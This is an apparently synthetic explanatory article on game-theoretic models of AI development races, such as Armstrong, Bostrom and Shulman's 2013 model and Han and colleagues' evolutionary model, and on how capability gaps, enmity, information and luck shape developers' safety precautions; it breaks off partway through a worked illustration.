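# How gaps in capability between leading and lagging AI developers affect their safety choices

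## What race models measure: capability, speed, resources and safety

A race model is a small mathematical game that represents competition between developers of artificial intelligence (AI). Economists and computer scientists build these models to find out when competition leads developers to take fewer precautions. The players can be companies or states. Each wants to finish first and must decide how careful to be. Being careful slows a player down or weakens it, but carelessness can lead to disaster.

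At any moment, one AI developer has the highest capability (the leader) and the others are behind it (the laggards). The difference in capability between the leader and the next developer is called the lead, or gap, and is often written Δ. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models two rival states, treats it as the frontrunner's advantage over the laggard. Intuitively, a long lead gives the leader time to be careful, but a laggard with little chance of winning may take more risks, and the leader may then feel it has to respond. The questions are therefore whether a wider lead makes the leader safer, whether a laggard takes more risks, and, if it does, whether this lowers the leader's safety standards. Published models give different results, largely because their builders made different assumptions about what a gap is and who gets hurt when something goes wrong.

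### The parts of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early and very simple model. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

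Suppose one team has a capability of 0.9 and its only rival has 0.5. If the rival takes no precautions, it scores 0.5, so the stronger team wins only if its safety level is below 0.4. Choosing a lower safety level to get ahead is called corner-cutting. The 0.4 limit equals the stronger team's lead in capability, and the model's main result is that the leader's safety depends on this lead.

The prize is whatever a developer gains by finishing first. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster. When enmity is low, a team has little reason to take risks to beat its rival, because it would be almost as happy if the rival won.

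*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a contest in which arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning the prize but doesn't guarantee it. With Gan's illustrative numbers, a lab that arrives a year ahead of two tied rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning, compared with one in three when all three arrive together.

Models also differ in what a developer gives up to be safe. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, it gives up strength. In *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), it gives up money and time. A safe developer pays a fee at every step and moves at speed 1, while an unsafe developer pays nothing and moves k times as fast. If k = 1.5, a race that takes a safe developer 90 weeks takes an unsafe one 60. (The paper calls the speed factor s, which here stands for safety.) In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026),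 firms do not choose a safety level. Safety knowledge grows at a steady pace whatever they do, and a firm can be careful only by slowing down.

### Three ways of being ahead

Capability is how far along a developer is. One company's model might complete programming jobs that take an expert eight hours, while its rival's can only complete jobs that take an expert one hour.

Speed is how fast a developer's capability improves. A rival whose model can handle jobs only an eighth as long as the leader's will catch up in a year and a half if that length doubles every three months for the rival and every six for the leader.

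A developer's resources are its money, staff and computing power. A large firm that started late may own ten times as many chips as either of these companies and still have the weakest model.

Capability, speed and resources are only loosely connected. Fudenberg and Koh define a firm's capability as its starting level plus the sum of all its past speeds, so a firm that pauses keeps its capability, and a gap between two firms persists after their speeds become equal. Gan assumes that quadrupling the computing power used for research only doubles the pace of progress at a given capability, so ten times the chips would give a little over three times the pace if the chips went into research. The labs in Gan's model also use chips to serve customers and to study safety, so a rich lab with many customers can be slow.

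A developer may be fast by nature or because it skips precautions, and a model should separate the two. Base speed, v, is how many times faster one developer is than another when both develop safely. The speed factor, k, is how many times faster a developer becomes by skipping precautions. Suppose two developers start level, with v = 2 and k = 1.5. The slower one loses to a safe rival even if it skips every precaution. If v were 1.2, skipping precautions would put it ahead. The temptation to be unsafe therefore depends on how k compares with v, and a model needs both to represent it.

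Resources also matter for safety because some precautions, such as a minimum evaluation team or an annual audit, have a fixed safety cost that is no lower for a smaller developer. A $10 million audit takes a tenth of a $100 million budget but a thousandth of a $10 billion one.

A finding about leads in capability may not hold for leads in speed or money. The same caution applies to measured gaps between real developers, since a developer can be ahead in one respect and behind in another.

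### Nash equilibrium in a race of two

Modellers usually predict what players will do by looking for a Nash equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) defines this as a mutual best response, meaning a set of choices in which no player would gain by changing only its own.

In a simplified version of the game in Han and colleagues, two equally fast developers race for a prize, and each develops either safely or unsafely. For a safe developer, the whole prize works out to 40 per month of development, so two safe developers, who finish together and split it, earn 20 a month each. If only one develops unsafely, it wins the whole prize in two thirds of the time, which comes to 60 a month, but it has a 70 percent chance of a disaster that wipes out its winnings, so it averages 18. Its safe rival finishes second and gets nothing. Two unsafe developers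 tie and average 9 each. The example leaves out the smaller sums that developers earn along the way and the direct cost of precautions.

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer is safe** | 20, 20 | 0, 18 |
| **Developer is unsafe** | 18, 0 | 9, 9 |

In each cell, the developer's payoff comes first and the rival's second. Both being safe is a Nash equilibrium, because a developer that switched to being unsafe on its own would cut its payoff from 20 to 18. Both being unsafe is also an equilibrium, because a developer that switched to being safe on its own would drop from 9 to 0. Each would get 20 instead of 9 if they switched to being safe together.

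Armstrong and colleagues describe how a race might reach such a position in practice. Each team reduces its precautions slightly, the others respond by reducing theirs, and this continues until no team gains by reducing them further.

A smaller danger makes the position worse. At a 50 percent chance of disaster, a lone unsafe developer averages 30, and two unsafe developers average 15 each. Each developer now does better by cutting corners, whatever its rival does. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both being unsafe is the only equilibrium even though each would get 20 if both were safe.

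### Evolutionary dynamics and risk dominance

When a game has two equilibria, the definition of equilibrium does not determine which one to expect. Evolutionary models address this by assuming that players copy strategies that earn more, rather than calculating the best one, so successful strategies spread. "Evolution" here can mean a change in beliefs and norms rather than a biological one, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

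In the version that Han and colleagues use, a developer earning f copies another earning g with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β(g − f))), where β sets how much earnings affect the choice. At β = 0 the probability is one half regardless of earnings, and at a high β a developer almost always copies one that earns more.

The same table can be applied to many developers who meet in random pairs. If a share x of them is safe, a safe developer earns 20x on average and an unsafe one earns 18x + 9(1 − x). Safe development earns more only when x is above 9/11, or about 82 percent. A population that starts with 90 percent safe developers therefore tends to become entirely safe, while one that starts with 70 percent tends to become entirely unsafe. Both outcomes are stable, but a much wider range of starting shares leads to the unsafe one.

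A strategy is risk-dominant if it does better than the alternative against opponents split evenly between the two. Against such a mix, safe development earns an average of 10 and unsafe development 13.5, so unsafe development is risk-dominant even though everyone would earn more if all were safe. (The "risk" is that of misjudging what others will do, not the risk of disaster.) The concept is useful because a single newcomer with the risk-dominant strategy is more likely to take over a population playing the other strategy than the reverse.

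Here is the same game at four levels of danger:

| Chance of disaster | Unsafe, rival safe | Unsafe, rival unsafe | Nash equilibria | Average against an even mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 48 | 24 | both unsafe | safe 10, unsafe 36 |
| 50% | 30 | 15 | both unsafe | safe 10, unsafe 22.5 |
| 70% | 18 | 9 | both safe; both unsafe | safe 10, unsafe 13.5 |
| 80% | 12 | 6 | both safe; both unsafe | safe 10, unsafe 9 |

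Han and colleagues derived general thresholds for races in which the prize is far larger than anything earned along the way. Developers are better off if all of them develop safely than if none do when the chance of disaster exceeds 1 − 1/k. Safe development is risk-dominant only when that chance exceeds 1 − 1/(3k). For k = 1.5, these thresholds are 33 and 78 percent, and between them imitation leads developers to unsafe development even though it leaves all of them worse off. Consistent with these thresholds, unsafe development took over at a 60 percent risk in their simulations of 100 developers, and safe development took over at 90 percent.

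### Who suffers the disaster, and who can cause it

The disaster in the table is a private risk, meaning that it harms only the developer that took the risk. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) models private risk with a race game in which a safe move advances a company by 1.0 step and an unsafe move by 1.5. A company that suffers a disaster loses everything it earned in the race, including the prize.

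When risk is shared, a disaster harms every developer. The 2013 model treats risk this way because, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out, a disaster leaves every team with a payoff of 0.

Han and colleagues tested whether the distinction matters by letting an unsafe developer's disaster destroy part or all of its safe rival's earnings too. In short races for a large prize, this made almost no difference because, as the table shows, a safe developer with an unsafe rival has already lost the prize and has little left to lose. In long races, where steady revenue matters more than the prize, sharing the harm made unsafe development more common because staying safe no longer protected a developer's earnings.

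However, the result for short races depends on the assumption in their model that a safe developer does not collect the prize even when its unsafe rival fails. If the survivor collected the prize instead, then at a 70 percent risk, a safe developer facing an unsafe rival would average 28, against about 15 if it also cut corners. Safety would then be the best reply to either choice by the rival. This advantage disappears if the disaster is shared, because neither developer survives to collect the prize.

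Shared risk can even have no effect on a developer's decision to deploy. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the same catastrophe term appears in every player's payoff, so it cancels when a player compares waiting with deploying. For example, suppose the prize is worth 10, the expected loss from a disaster is 100 for everyone, and a rival will deploy in any case. Deploying first gives 10 − 100 = −90, and waiting gives 0 − 100 = −100. Deploying first is better by 10, and the difference would be the same if the expected loss were 1,000.

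The argument works only if one developer's restraint leaves the danger unchanged. Gan assumes that each lab's speed adds to the danger, so slowing down reduces it somewhat. With three equal labs, though, two thirds of the harm from one lab's extra speed falls on its rivals, and the lab ignores that part. Fudenberg and Koh also model a shared disaster, and find that a high enough risk rules out perpetual racing. The effect of shared risk therefore depends largely on whether a developer can reduce that risk by holding back.

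The total risk in a race model also depends on which developers can cause a disaster. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the winning team can, so a reckless laggard that loses does harm only by affecting the leader's choices. In Gan's model, a catastrophe at any lab destroys every lab's stake. If three developers each have an independent 10 percent chance of causing a disaster, the total risk is 10 percent when only the winner can cause one and about 27 percent when any of them can.

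Many of the results on leads depend on whether a model assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster or that any developer can. If only the winner can, a leader that is sure to win controls the whole risk through its own safety level, and a wide lead lets it be careful without reducing its chance of winning. Even a very careful leader remains exposed to the risk from laggards if any developer can cause a disaster that harms everybody.

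## The 2013 model in which the leader's safety depends on its lead

Armstrong and colleagues modeled how safe the winner of an AI race would be. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety (c − s), wins, and only the winner can cause a disaster. The winner's safety depends on its lead, the enmity between teams, and what the teams know about their own and each other's capabilities.

Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. The model has three cases. Under public information, every team knows every team's capability. Under private information, each team knows only its own. Under no information, no team knows any team's capability, including its own.

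### How a lead turns into safety

Suppose capabilities are public and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the second team can overtake it only by dropping its own safety to just under s − Δ. The second team would then win, and its project would succeed with probability of about s − Δ, so overtaking is worth about s − Δ to it. If the second team stays behind, the leader wins and succeeds with probability s, which the second team values at s(1 − e).

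The second team therefore overtakes if s − Δ is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader can raise its safety to Δ/e without giving the second team a reason to overtake. Going lower would only add to its own risk, because it would win anyway. Its safety is therefore Δ/e, or 1 if the lead is at least as large as e.

With a lead of 0.2 and e = 1, the leader's safety is 0.2, which means an 80 percent chance of disaster. With the same lead and e = 0.5, its safety is 0.4. The other team would then have to lower its safety to 0.2 to overtake. It gains nothing by doing so, because it values its rival's success half as much as its own, and a 0.4 chance that the leader succeeds is therefore worth the same to it as a 0.2 chance of succeeding itself. If the leader chose a safety of 0.6, the other team could win with a safety just under 0.4, which is better for it than the 0.3 (half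 of 0.6) it would get from staying behind.

A reckless laggard lowers the leader's safety in this model, even though the laggard loses every race and never causes a disaster itself. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, generalised the model and showed that in the 2013 version the laggard's safety is 1 − e times the leader's, so at e = 1 the laggard takes no precautions. When Δ = 0.2 and e = 0.5, the laggard's safety is 0.2, which brings its score level with the leader's, and the model gives ties to the leader. If the laggard were more careful, the leader could also be more careful and still win.

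"Enmity" is a slightly misleading name for e, because e also depends on how bad a disaster would be. Suppose a team values winning at 1, losing at 0 and a disaster at −9. On the 2013 model's scale, where winning is worth 1 and a disaster is worth 0, losing is worth 0.9, so e is 0.1 and a lead of 0.1 is enough for full safety. Teams that hate each other can still have a low e if they consider a disaster much worse than losing.

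### The importance of capability

μ is the highest capability a team could have, not the size of the lead. It measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. Dropping every precaution adds at most 1 to a team's score. If μ is 0.1, that outweighs any difference in capability, so a weak but reckless team can beat a strong and careful one. If μ is 10, most teams are too far apart in capability for precautions to affect who wins.

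A higher μ makes a large lead more likely but doesn't guarantee one. With two teams, the average lead is a third of μ. Even at μ = 10, they might be only 0.05 apart, and at e = 1 the leader's safety would then be 0.05.

The overall disaster risk is the average over all possible leads. For two teams with e = 1 and μ = 1, the leader's safety equals its lead, which averages one third, so the risk is 67 percent. At μ = 2 the average lead is two thirds, but the risk is 42 percent rather than 33, because a quarter of races have a lead greater than 1 and any lead beyond 1 adds no safety.

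Armstrong and colleagues doubt that anyone can change μ much, since it depends mostly on the technology. They suggest steering research towards approaches in which taking risks brings little advantage. They are more hopeful about reducing enmity, for example by sharing discoveries or merging projects. Mergers would also increase the average lead by reducing the number of teams, since the average lead is μ/(n + 1) for n teams, or a sixth of μ for five teams.

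### Why knowing more can make a race more dangerous

If no team knows any capabilities, all of them choose the same safety level and each wins one race in n. Suppose a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s − s(1 − e), or se, so the expected gain is εse/μ. But in the one race in n that the team would have won anyway, the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(en), so this is the equilibrium safety level, up to a maximum of 1.

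When each team knows its own capability x, its safety level is instead

s(x) = x/(en − e + 1),

again up to a maximum of 1. With two teams and e = 1, this is half the team's capability. A team with a capability of 0.4 chooses a safety level of 0.2, and one with a capability of 1.6 chooses 0.8. Weaker teams take more risk.

Cutting safety hurts a team only in the races it wins. A team that knows it is weak expects to win few races, so it loses little by cutting safety. Stronger teams expect this and have to take it into account. At μ = 2 and e = 1, two teams that knew neither team's capability would both be fully safe, but if each knows its own, any team below the maximum capability takes some risk.

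The report's formulas give the following disaster risks for two teams:

| Enmity and importance of capability | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| **e = 1, μ = 1** | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| **e = 1, μ = 2** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **e = 0.5, μ = 1** | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| **e = 0.5, μ = 2** | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Having no information is safest in every row. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to this case, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work.

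Public information can be riskier than private information. Under private information, the winner takes risks only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. Under public information, even a very strong leader takes risks if the second team is close behind. With two teams, μ = 10 and e = 1, both teams are weak enough to take risks in only 4 percent of races, but the lead is too small for full safety in 19 percent. The total risk is about 1 percent under private information and about 10 percent under public information.

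This order reverses when both e and μ are low, as in the third row of the table. With e = 0.5, a leader that knows its position needs a lead of 0.5 to be fully safe, and some leaders have a lead that large. A team that knows only its own capability would need a capability of 1.5, which is impossible if the maximum is 1.

Private information also produces an exception to the rule that more teams mean more danger. At e = 0.5 and μ = 2, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 19 to 44 percent. At μ = 5, the same change lowers the risk from 3 percent to a little over 1 percent, because the best of five teams is rarely weak.

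Armstrong and colleagues conclude that outsiders might encourage teams to share information when capability and enmity are both low, and to keep it secret when either is higher. They add that secrecy can get in the way of building trust, which is one of the main ways to reduce enmity.

### What changes when luck matters

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues replace this with a contest between two states in which a higher score only improves the odds of winning. The size of the improvement depends on a number m, which they call decisiveness. A state whose score is 0.2 higher than its rival's wins 55 percent of the time at m = 1 and 88 percent at m = 10. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the 2013 model.

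Luck makes close races less dangerous. In the 2013 model, two equally capable teams take no precautions, because the slightest cut in safety would decide the race. When luck also affects the outcome, a small cut ε in a state's safety level s raises its chance of winning by only about mε/4. At e = 1 winning is worth s, so the gain is smε/4. The loss is ε/2, since the state would have won half the time anyway. The gain and loss are equal at s = 2/m, so two equal states choose a safety level of 0.2 at m = 10 and 0.4 at m = 5, and are fully safe at m = 2 or below.

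A lead still makes the leader safer, but now the laggard sometimes wins. With a lead of 0.2, m = 10 and e = 1, the equilibrium safety levels are about 0.29 for the leader and 0.15 for the laggard, and the laggard wins about 35 percent of the time. The total risk is about 76 percent, compared with 80 percent in the 2013 model. It is lower because the extra care that both states take outweighs the added risk from the more reckless state sometimes deploying its system.

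Luck also changes the result about information. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is safer than private information unless decisiveness is high. In their main example, with μ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, the switch happens at m = 6. In their explanation, most of the risk under public information comes from closely matched states, which become much more careful as soon as a small cut in safety no longer decides the race. Under private information, the risk comes largely from states that know they are weak, and their incentives change more slowly.

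Even at the extreme, public information isn't always much riskier than private information. For the same μ and e, the 2013 formulas give a risk of about 49 percent under both. Knowing nothing is never riskier than having private information, whatever the level of decisiveness, but Emery-Xu and colleagues consider that case unrealistic because a state usually has some idea of its own abilities.

Emery-Xu and colleagues recommend being open about capabilities early in a technology's development, when progress is uncertain, and more secretive near the end, when everyone can see what it will take to win. This is hard to apply to AI because nobody has measured m. They admit that it is difficult to quantify and suggest looking at how certain the competitors sound. But competitors can be certain and wrong, and the researchers warn that hype about rapid progress could lead states to cut corners for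 an advantage that doesn't exist.

Two extensions of the model address how a reckless rival affects others. In the first, the loser's precautions also affect the chance of disaster, as they might if both states run dangerous tests. Both states then take less care, because each benefits less from its own precautions. If the winner's and loser's precautions count equally, e = 1 and neither state knows its capability, the safety level can fall to half what it would otherwise be. A later section covers a model in which any developer can cause the disaster. In the second extension, states differ in how much they mind a disaster. A state that minds a great deal chooses a lower safety level when its rival doesn't than when its rival shares its concern.

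### Evidence from earlier technology races

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with cases from the Cold War and the Second World War. In the clearest case, the Soviet Union exaggerated its intercontinental missile programme in the late 1950s, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviets were far ahead. The United States responded by building missiles quickly. By the time it discovered the mistake in 1961, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. This fits the private-information case, in which a state that believes it is weak takes more risk.

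The paper's example of a close race under public information is the space race. The United States had underestimated Soviet progress and wasn't in a hurry until the Soviets launched Sputnik in October 1957. The Americans then revived a delayed satellite project, failed in a test that December and reached orbit in January 1958. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret between 1979 and 1990 without setting off a race with its rivals. The paper's example of a wide and publicly known gap is the one between the nuclear powers and the many countries that joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty instead of trying to catch up.

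The atomic bomb is their example of rising decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the American and British governments believed a bomb was achievable. The United States greatly increased its spending and later went ahead with the first test, even though Edward Teller, a physicist on the project, still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere.

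These cases are weaker evidence about safety than about speed. Most of them show states building more weapons, or building them sooner, when they thought they were behind or level. Only the atomic bomb case provides much evidence about precautions. The cases were also chosen to illustrate the model, so they can't test it. The missile race shows that a state's belief about the gap can matter more than the gap itself, since the United States behaved like a laggard while it was ahead.

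### Using a windfall clause to make a small lead go further

Since the leader's safety is Δ/e, a policy that lowers e can make the leader safer without changing the lead. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* applies this idea to an agreement in which developers promise to donate a share τ of any enormous profits from AI to good causes. Losing is then less bad for a developer, because the winner keeps less and the losers benefit from the donations.

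The effect depends on how much developers value the donations. The paper measures this with a number d between 0 and 1 (it uses a different symbol). At 0, a developer values donated money as much as its own profits, and at 1 it considers a donation as bad as a disaster. The clause multiplies e by (1 − τ)/(1 − τd), and the leader's safety is the lead divided by this smaller e.

The leader in the earlier example, with Δ = 0.2 and e = 0.5, had a safety of 0.4. If d is 0.2, a promise to donate half the prize lowers e to about 0.28 and raises the leader's safety to 0.72. A promise to donate about 65 percent makes the leader fully safe. The leader is also better off, because it gets a prize worth 0.87 to it for certain instead of a 40 percent chance of a prize worth 1.

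Developers can agree on this figure only if they already know the lead. If they sign before anyone knows who is ahead, they would have to promise the whole prize to guarantee full safety, because the lead might turn out to be tiny. With two developers, μ = 2 and e = 0.5, signing on those terms is still worthwhile for them if d is below about 0.4. They are most willing to sign when the race is most dangerous. A leader that is already far enough ahead to be fully safe gains nothing from signing, but safety doesn't require the clause in that case.

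The clause works this well because the leader's safety is very sensitive to e in the 2013 model. It also depends on every developer joining and believing that the winner will pay. According to the paper, a company with such a powerful technology might disrupt any legal attempt to collect the money.

### How far the result depends on its assumptions

In the abstract of their 2016 article, Armstrong and colleagues offer the model as a guide to policy only if its results "persist in more realistic models and analysis". Some of these results hold up better than others.

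In the model, each unit of safety lowers a team's score by one unit, however careful the team already is. In practice, the first precautions may lower the score less than later ones. Suppose a safety level of s lowers the score by s² instead of s. With a lead of 0.2 and e = 1, the leader's safety would then be about 0.45 instead of 0.2. A larger lead still makes the leader safer, but the exact formula no longer holds. Some precautions might even improve performance. A commenter in *AI arms race*, a 2017 discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, suggested that developers may have to solve some control problems just to make their systems work. To the extent that this is true, there is no trade-off between safety and performance.

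The public-information result also requires the leader to know its lead exactly. If the true lead is 0.2 and e = 1, the disaster risk should be 80 percent. If the leader thinks its lead is only 0.1, it chooses a safety level of 0.1 and the risk rises to 90 percent. If it thinks its lead is 0.3, it chooses 0.3, and a second team that knows the true lead can overtake it with a safety level just under 0.1. The risk is then slightly above 90 percent, about the same as when the leader underestimates its lead.

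Each team also makes a single decision and sticks to it. Another commenter in *AI arms race* objected that a lab might become much more careful once its leaders believed their work was close to being dangerous. If so, learning about its own progress could make a lab safer, contrary to the model's prediction. Armstrong and colleagues mention a race that unfolds over time as a possible refinement, and later models include one. Fudenberg and Koh let two firms change speed at any moment. In their model, according to Gan, hidden capabilities make it harder for firms to keep to a slow pace, presumably because a firm can't respond to a rival's acceleration if it can't see it. This is nearly the opposite of the 2013 warning about too much information. The difference matters for disclosure policy because secrecy may help when teams choose only once, but can undermine restraint that depends on each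 firm watching the other.

For laggards, the model's most important assumption is that the team with the highest score always wins. When information is public, the leader can work out exactly how careful it can be and still win, so the second team gains nothing by taking risks with safety. If luck gives the second team a real chance, that team can win while taking fewer precautions than the leader, as it does in Emery-Xu and colleagues' version. Laggards also take more risks in some other models of rival states, including *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, where the leader may pause while the laggard keeps racing.

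## Evolutionary models of races between developers of unequal speed

In the 2013 model, the leader starts out with more capability than its rivals. In the evolutionary model of Han and colleagues, all developers start out identical, and one moves faster than another only if it skips precautions. The model therefore explains how a race between equals can become unsafe, but it needs an extra assumption to explain how a natural speed advantage affects safety.

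### Payoffs for safe and unsafe developers

Two developers race to complete W development steps. The first to finish receives a prize B, and they split it if they tie. In each round, they also share a market worth b in proportion to their speeds. A safe developer needs W rounds and pays a safety cost c in each. An unsafe developer pays no safety cost and needs only W/k rounds, but with probability p it suffers a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned, including the prize. A developer that is unsafe in half of its rounds faces half this risk.

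The main comparison is between two strategies, Always Safe and Always Unsafe. Han and colleagues score each one by its average earnings per round:

| | Rival is Always Safe | Rival is Always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Always Safe** | B/(2W) + b/2 − c | b/(k + 1) − c |
| **Always Unsafe** | (1 − p)[kB/W + kb/(k + 1)] | (1 − p)[kB/(2W) + b/2] |

Two safe developers split the prize B after W rounds, so each earns B/(2W) per round. An unsafe developer moves k times as fast, so against a safe rival it takes the whole prize in W/k rounds, or kB/W per round, and gets k/(k + 1) of the market. Everything an unsafe developer earns is multiplied by 1 − p, its chance of avoiding a disaster.

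In the full model, customers may also discover in any round that a developer is unsafe and refuse its product. A safe rival then gets the whole market for that round. The unsafe developer can still win the prize, so this monitoring has little effect in a short race.

Han and colleagues mostly use B = 10,000, b = 4, c = 1 and k = 1.5, and their standard short race has 100 steps. Without monitoring and with a 60 percent risk of disaster, this race is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Two safe developers average 51 each. If one becomes unsafe, it averages 61 and its safe rival 0.6. If both are unsafe, each averages about 31.

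### The three zones

When the prize is far larger than anything a developer earns along the way, b and c make almost no difference. Two safe developers then earn B/(2W) each, and two unsafe ones earn (1 − p)kB/(2W) each. Being safe together is better if 1 > (1 − p)k, which gives

p > 1 − 1/k.

Which strategy spreads by imitation depends on how each does against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals. A safe developer gets half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer gets the whole prize against a safe rival and half of it against an unsafe one, multiplied in both cases by (1 − p)k. Safe development is therefore risk-dominant if 1/2 > (1 − p)k × 3/2, or

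p > 1 − 1/(3k).

The 3 appears because an unsafe developer collects three times as much of the prize as a safe one would against the same two rivals.

At k = 1.5, the two boundaries are 33 and 78 percent. Han and colleagues call the area above 78 percent the compliance zone, because developers become safe there without outside pressure. The innovation zone is below 33 percent, where developers are unsafe and earn more that way. The dilemma zone is between the boundaries, where developers cut corners even though they would all do better if all were safe. Including market income moves each boundary by less than half a percentage point with the standard numbers for a short race.

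The payoffs also give a third boundary. Mutual safety is a Nash equilibrium only if half the prize is worth more than a risky attempt at all of it, which requires p > 1 − 1/(2k). At k = 1.5, p must be above 67 percent. If p is between 67 and 78 percent, two developers that are already safe have no reason to change, but a population that learns by imitation would still tend to become unsafe.

| Speed factor k | All earn more if safe | Mutual safety is an equilibrium | Imitation favours safety |
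|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | above 9% | above 55% | above 70% |
| 1.5 | above 33% | above 67% | above 78% |
| 2 | above 50% | above 75% | above 83% |
| 3 | above 67% | above 83% | above 89% |

A higher speed factor makes developers unsafe over a wider range of risks. It also narrows the dilemma zone, because developers earn more by being unsafe in a larger part of that range.

More competitors widen the dilemma zone. For N developers, imitation favours safety only if p exceeds 1 − 1/(N × H × k), where H is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N. With k = 1.5, this upper boundary rises from 78 percent for two developers to 94 percent for five, while the lower boundary stays at 33 percent. A larger group is more likely to have at least one developer that is unsafe and wins.

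The innovation zone depends on measuring earnings per round. Finishing in two thirds of the time makes the prize count for 1.5 times as much, which is reasonable if a developer can start another race as soon as it finishes the first. If there is only one prize, total earnings may be a better measure. In that case, k drops out of both conditions. At any level of risk, developers would be better off if all were safe, but imitation would still favour unsafe development when the risk is below 67 percent.

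Han and colleagues measure social welfare by the average earnings of developers, which excludes harm to the public. Unsafe development in the innovation zone could therefore be profitable for every developer and still be bad for everyone else.

### Long races and penalties

In a race of a million steps, the prize is worth 0.01 per round to a safe developer that finishes alone, while the market is worth 4. An unsafe developer with a safe rival therefore gains 60 percent of the market rather than all of a large prize. Without monitoring, two safe developers earn 1 each per round and two unsafe ones earn 2(1 − p) each, where p is the risk. Both are therefore better off safe if the risk exceeds 50 percent, but imitation favours safety only if it exceeds 64 percent.

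Monitoring has a large effect in a long race because market income is most of what a developer can lose. If the chance of discovery is 50 percent in every round, imitation favours safety at any level of risk. But if the chance is below 33 percent, developers would earn more if all of them were unsafe. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should encourage risk-taking in such cases. This reverses their advice for short races, and it follows only if developers' earnings are a good measure of what society wants.

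The right policy therefore depends on the zone and the length of the race, and regulators of a new technology are unlikely to know either. Han (2022), in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*, compares two kinds of penalty for short races. Penalising every unsafe developer reduces corner-cutting in the dilemma zone but also discourages profitable risk-taking in the innovation zone. Penalising only those that have broken a voluntary promise to be safe reduces corner-cutting in the dilemma zone without discouraging this risk-taking.

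A penalty can also take away the speed that a developer gained by being unsafe. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) adds a second population of private regulators to the model. A high-quality regulator spends more on testing and is more likely to catch an unsafe company, which then has to slow down to a fraction of the safe speed. Companies see how good their regulator is before they choose, and they switch from unsafe to safe development if detection is good enough.

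If a government pays regulators only for catching unsafe companies, a good regulator earns little because it deters corner-cutting and so has few companies to catch. Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators by default and withholding payment when they miss unsafe behaviour they should have detected.

### Who copies whom when developers differ

Bova and colleagues give all companies the same base speed, as does *Humans Are More Diverse*, although in the latter one company can fall behind another during the race because each chooses again in every round. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* gives one side a built-in advantage, but it models a single decision by each of two states, with no imitation.

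Giving developers different base speeds in an evolutionary model raises the question of who copies whom. In *Asymmetric evolutionary games*, McAvoy and Hauert (2015) find that when players differ in their environments or their own characteristics, evolution by imitation can work in importantly different ways from evolution by reproduction, even if the difference isn't apparent when all players are alike. In an AI race, a slow developer can copy a fast rival's precautions but not its speed. If the fast rival is safe and earns a lot, slow developers might adopt its precautions even though those precautions had nothing to do with its success.

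One way to avoid this is to treat fast and slow developers as separate populations whose members copy only each other. *Finite-population evolution with rare mutations in asymmetric games* (2015) provides a method for analyzing such games. A strategy's payoff in one population depends on what the other populations do, not on how common the strategy is within its own population.

### An illustration with a built-in difference in speed

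The following illustration, which is not a published model, extends the race in Han and colleagues to two developers with different base speeds, v for the fast one and 1 for the slow one. Skipping precautions multiplies either developer's speed by k. The prize is the only payoff, and the loser gets nothing even if the winner has a disaster.

Suppose k = 1.5, the risk of disaster is 80 percent, and the prize averages 40 per month for a developer that finishes alone at speed 1. Two developers of equal speed would be in the compliance zone. The table gives the average monthly payoffs for a wide difference in speed (v = 2) and a narrow one (v = 1.2), with the fast developer's payoff first.

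| Fast developer | Slow developer | v = 2 | v = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 80, 0 | 48, 0 |
| Safe | Unsafe | 80, 0 | 0, 12 |
| Unsafe | Safe | 24, 0 | 14.4, 0 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 24, 0 | 14.4, 0 |

When v is greater than k, the slow developer can't win even by cutting corners. It earns nothing whatever either developer does, so it has no reason to prefer being safe or unsafe. The fast developer always wins the race and only has to decide whether finishing sooner is worth the risk, p. It earns 40v if it is safe and (1 − p) × 40kv if it isn't, so it stays safe whenever p exceeds 1 − 1/k. At k = 1.5 this threshold is 33 percent, compared with the 78 percent at which imitation makes two equal developers safe.

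When v is between 1 and k, the best replies are different:

- If the fast developer is safe, the slow one does better by being unsafe, because it gets 12 instead of 0.
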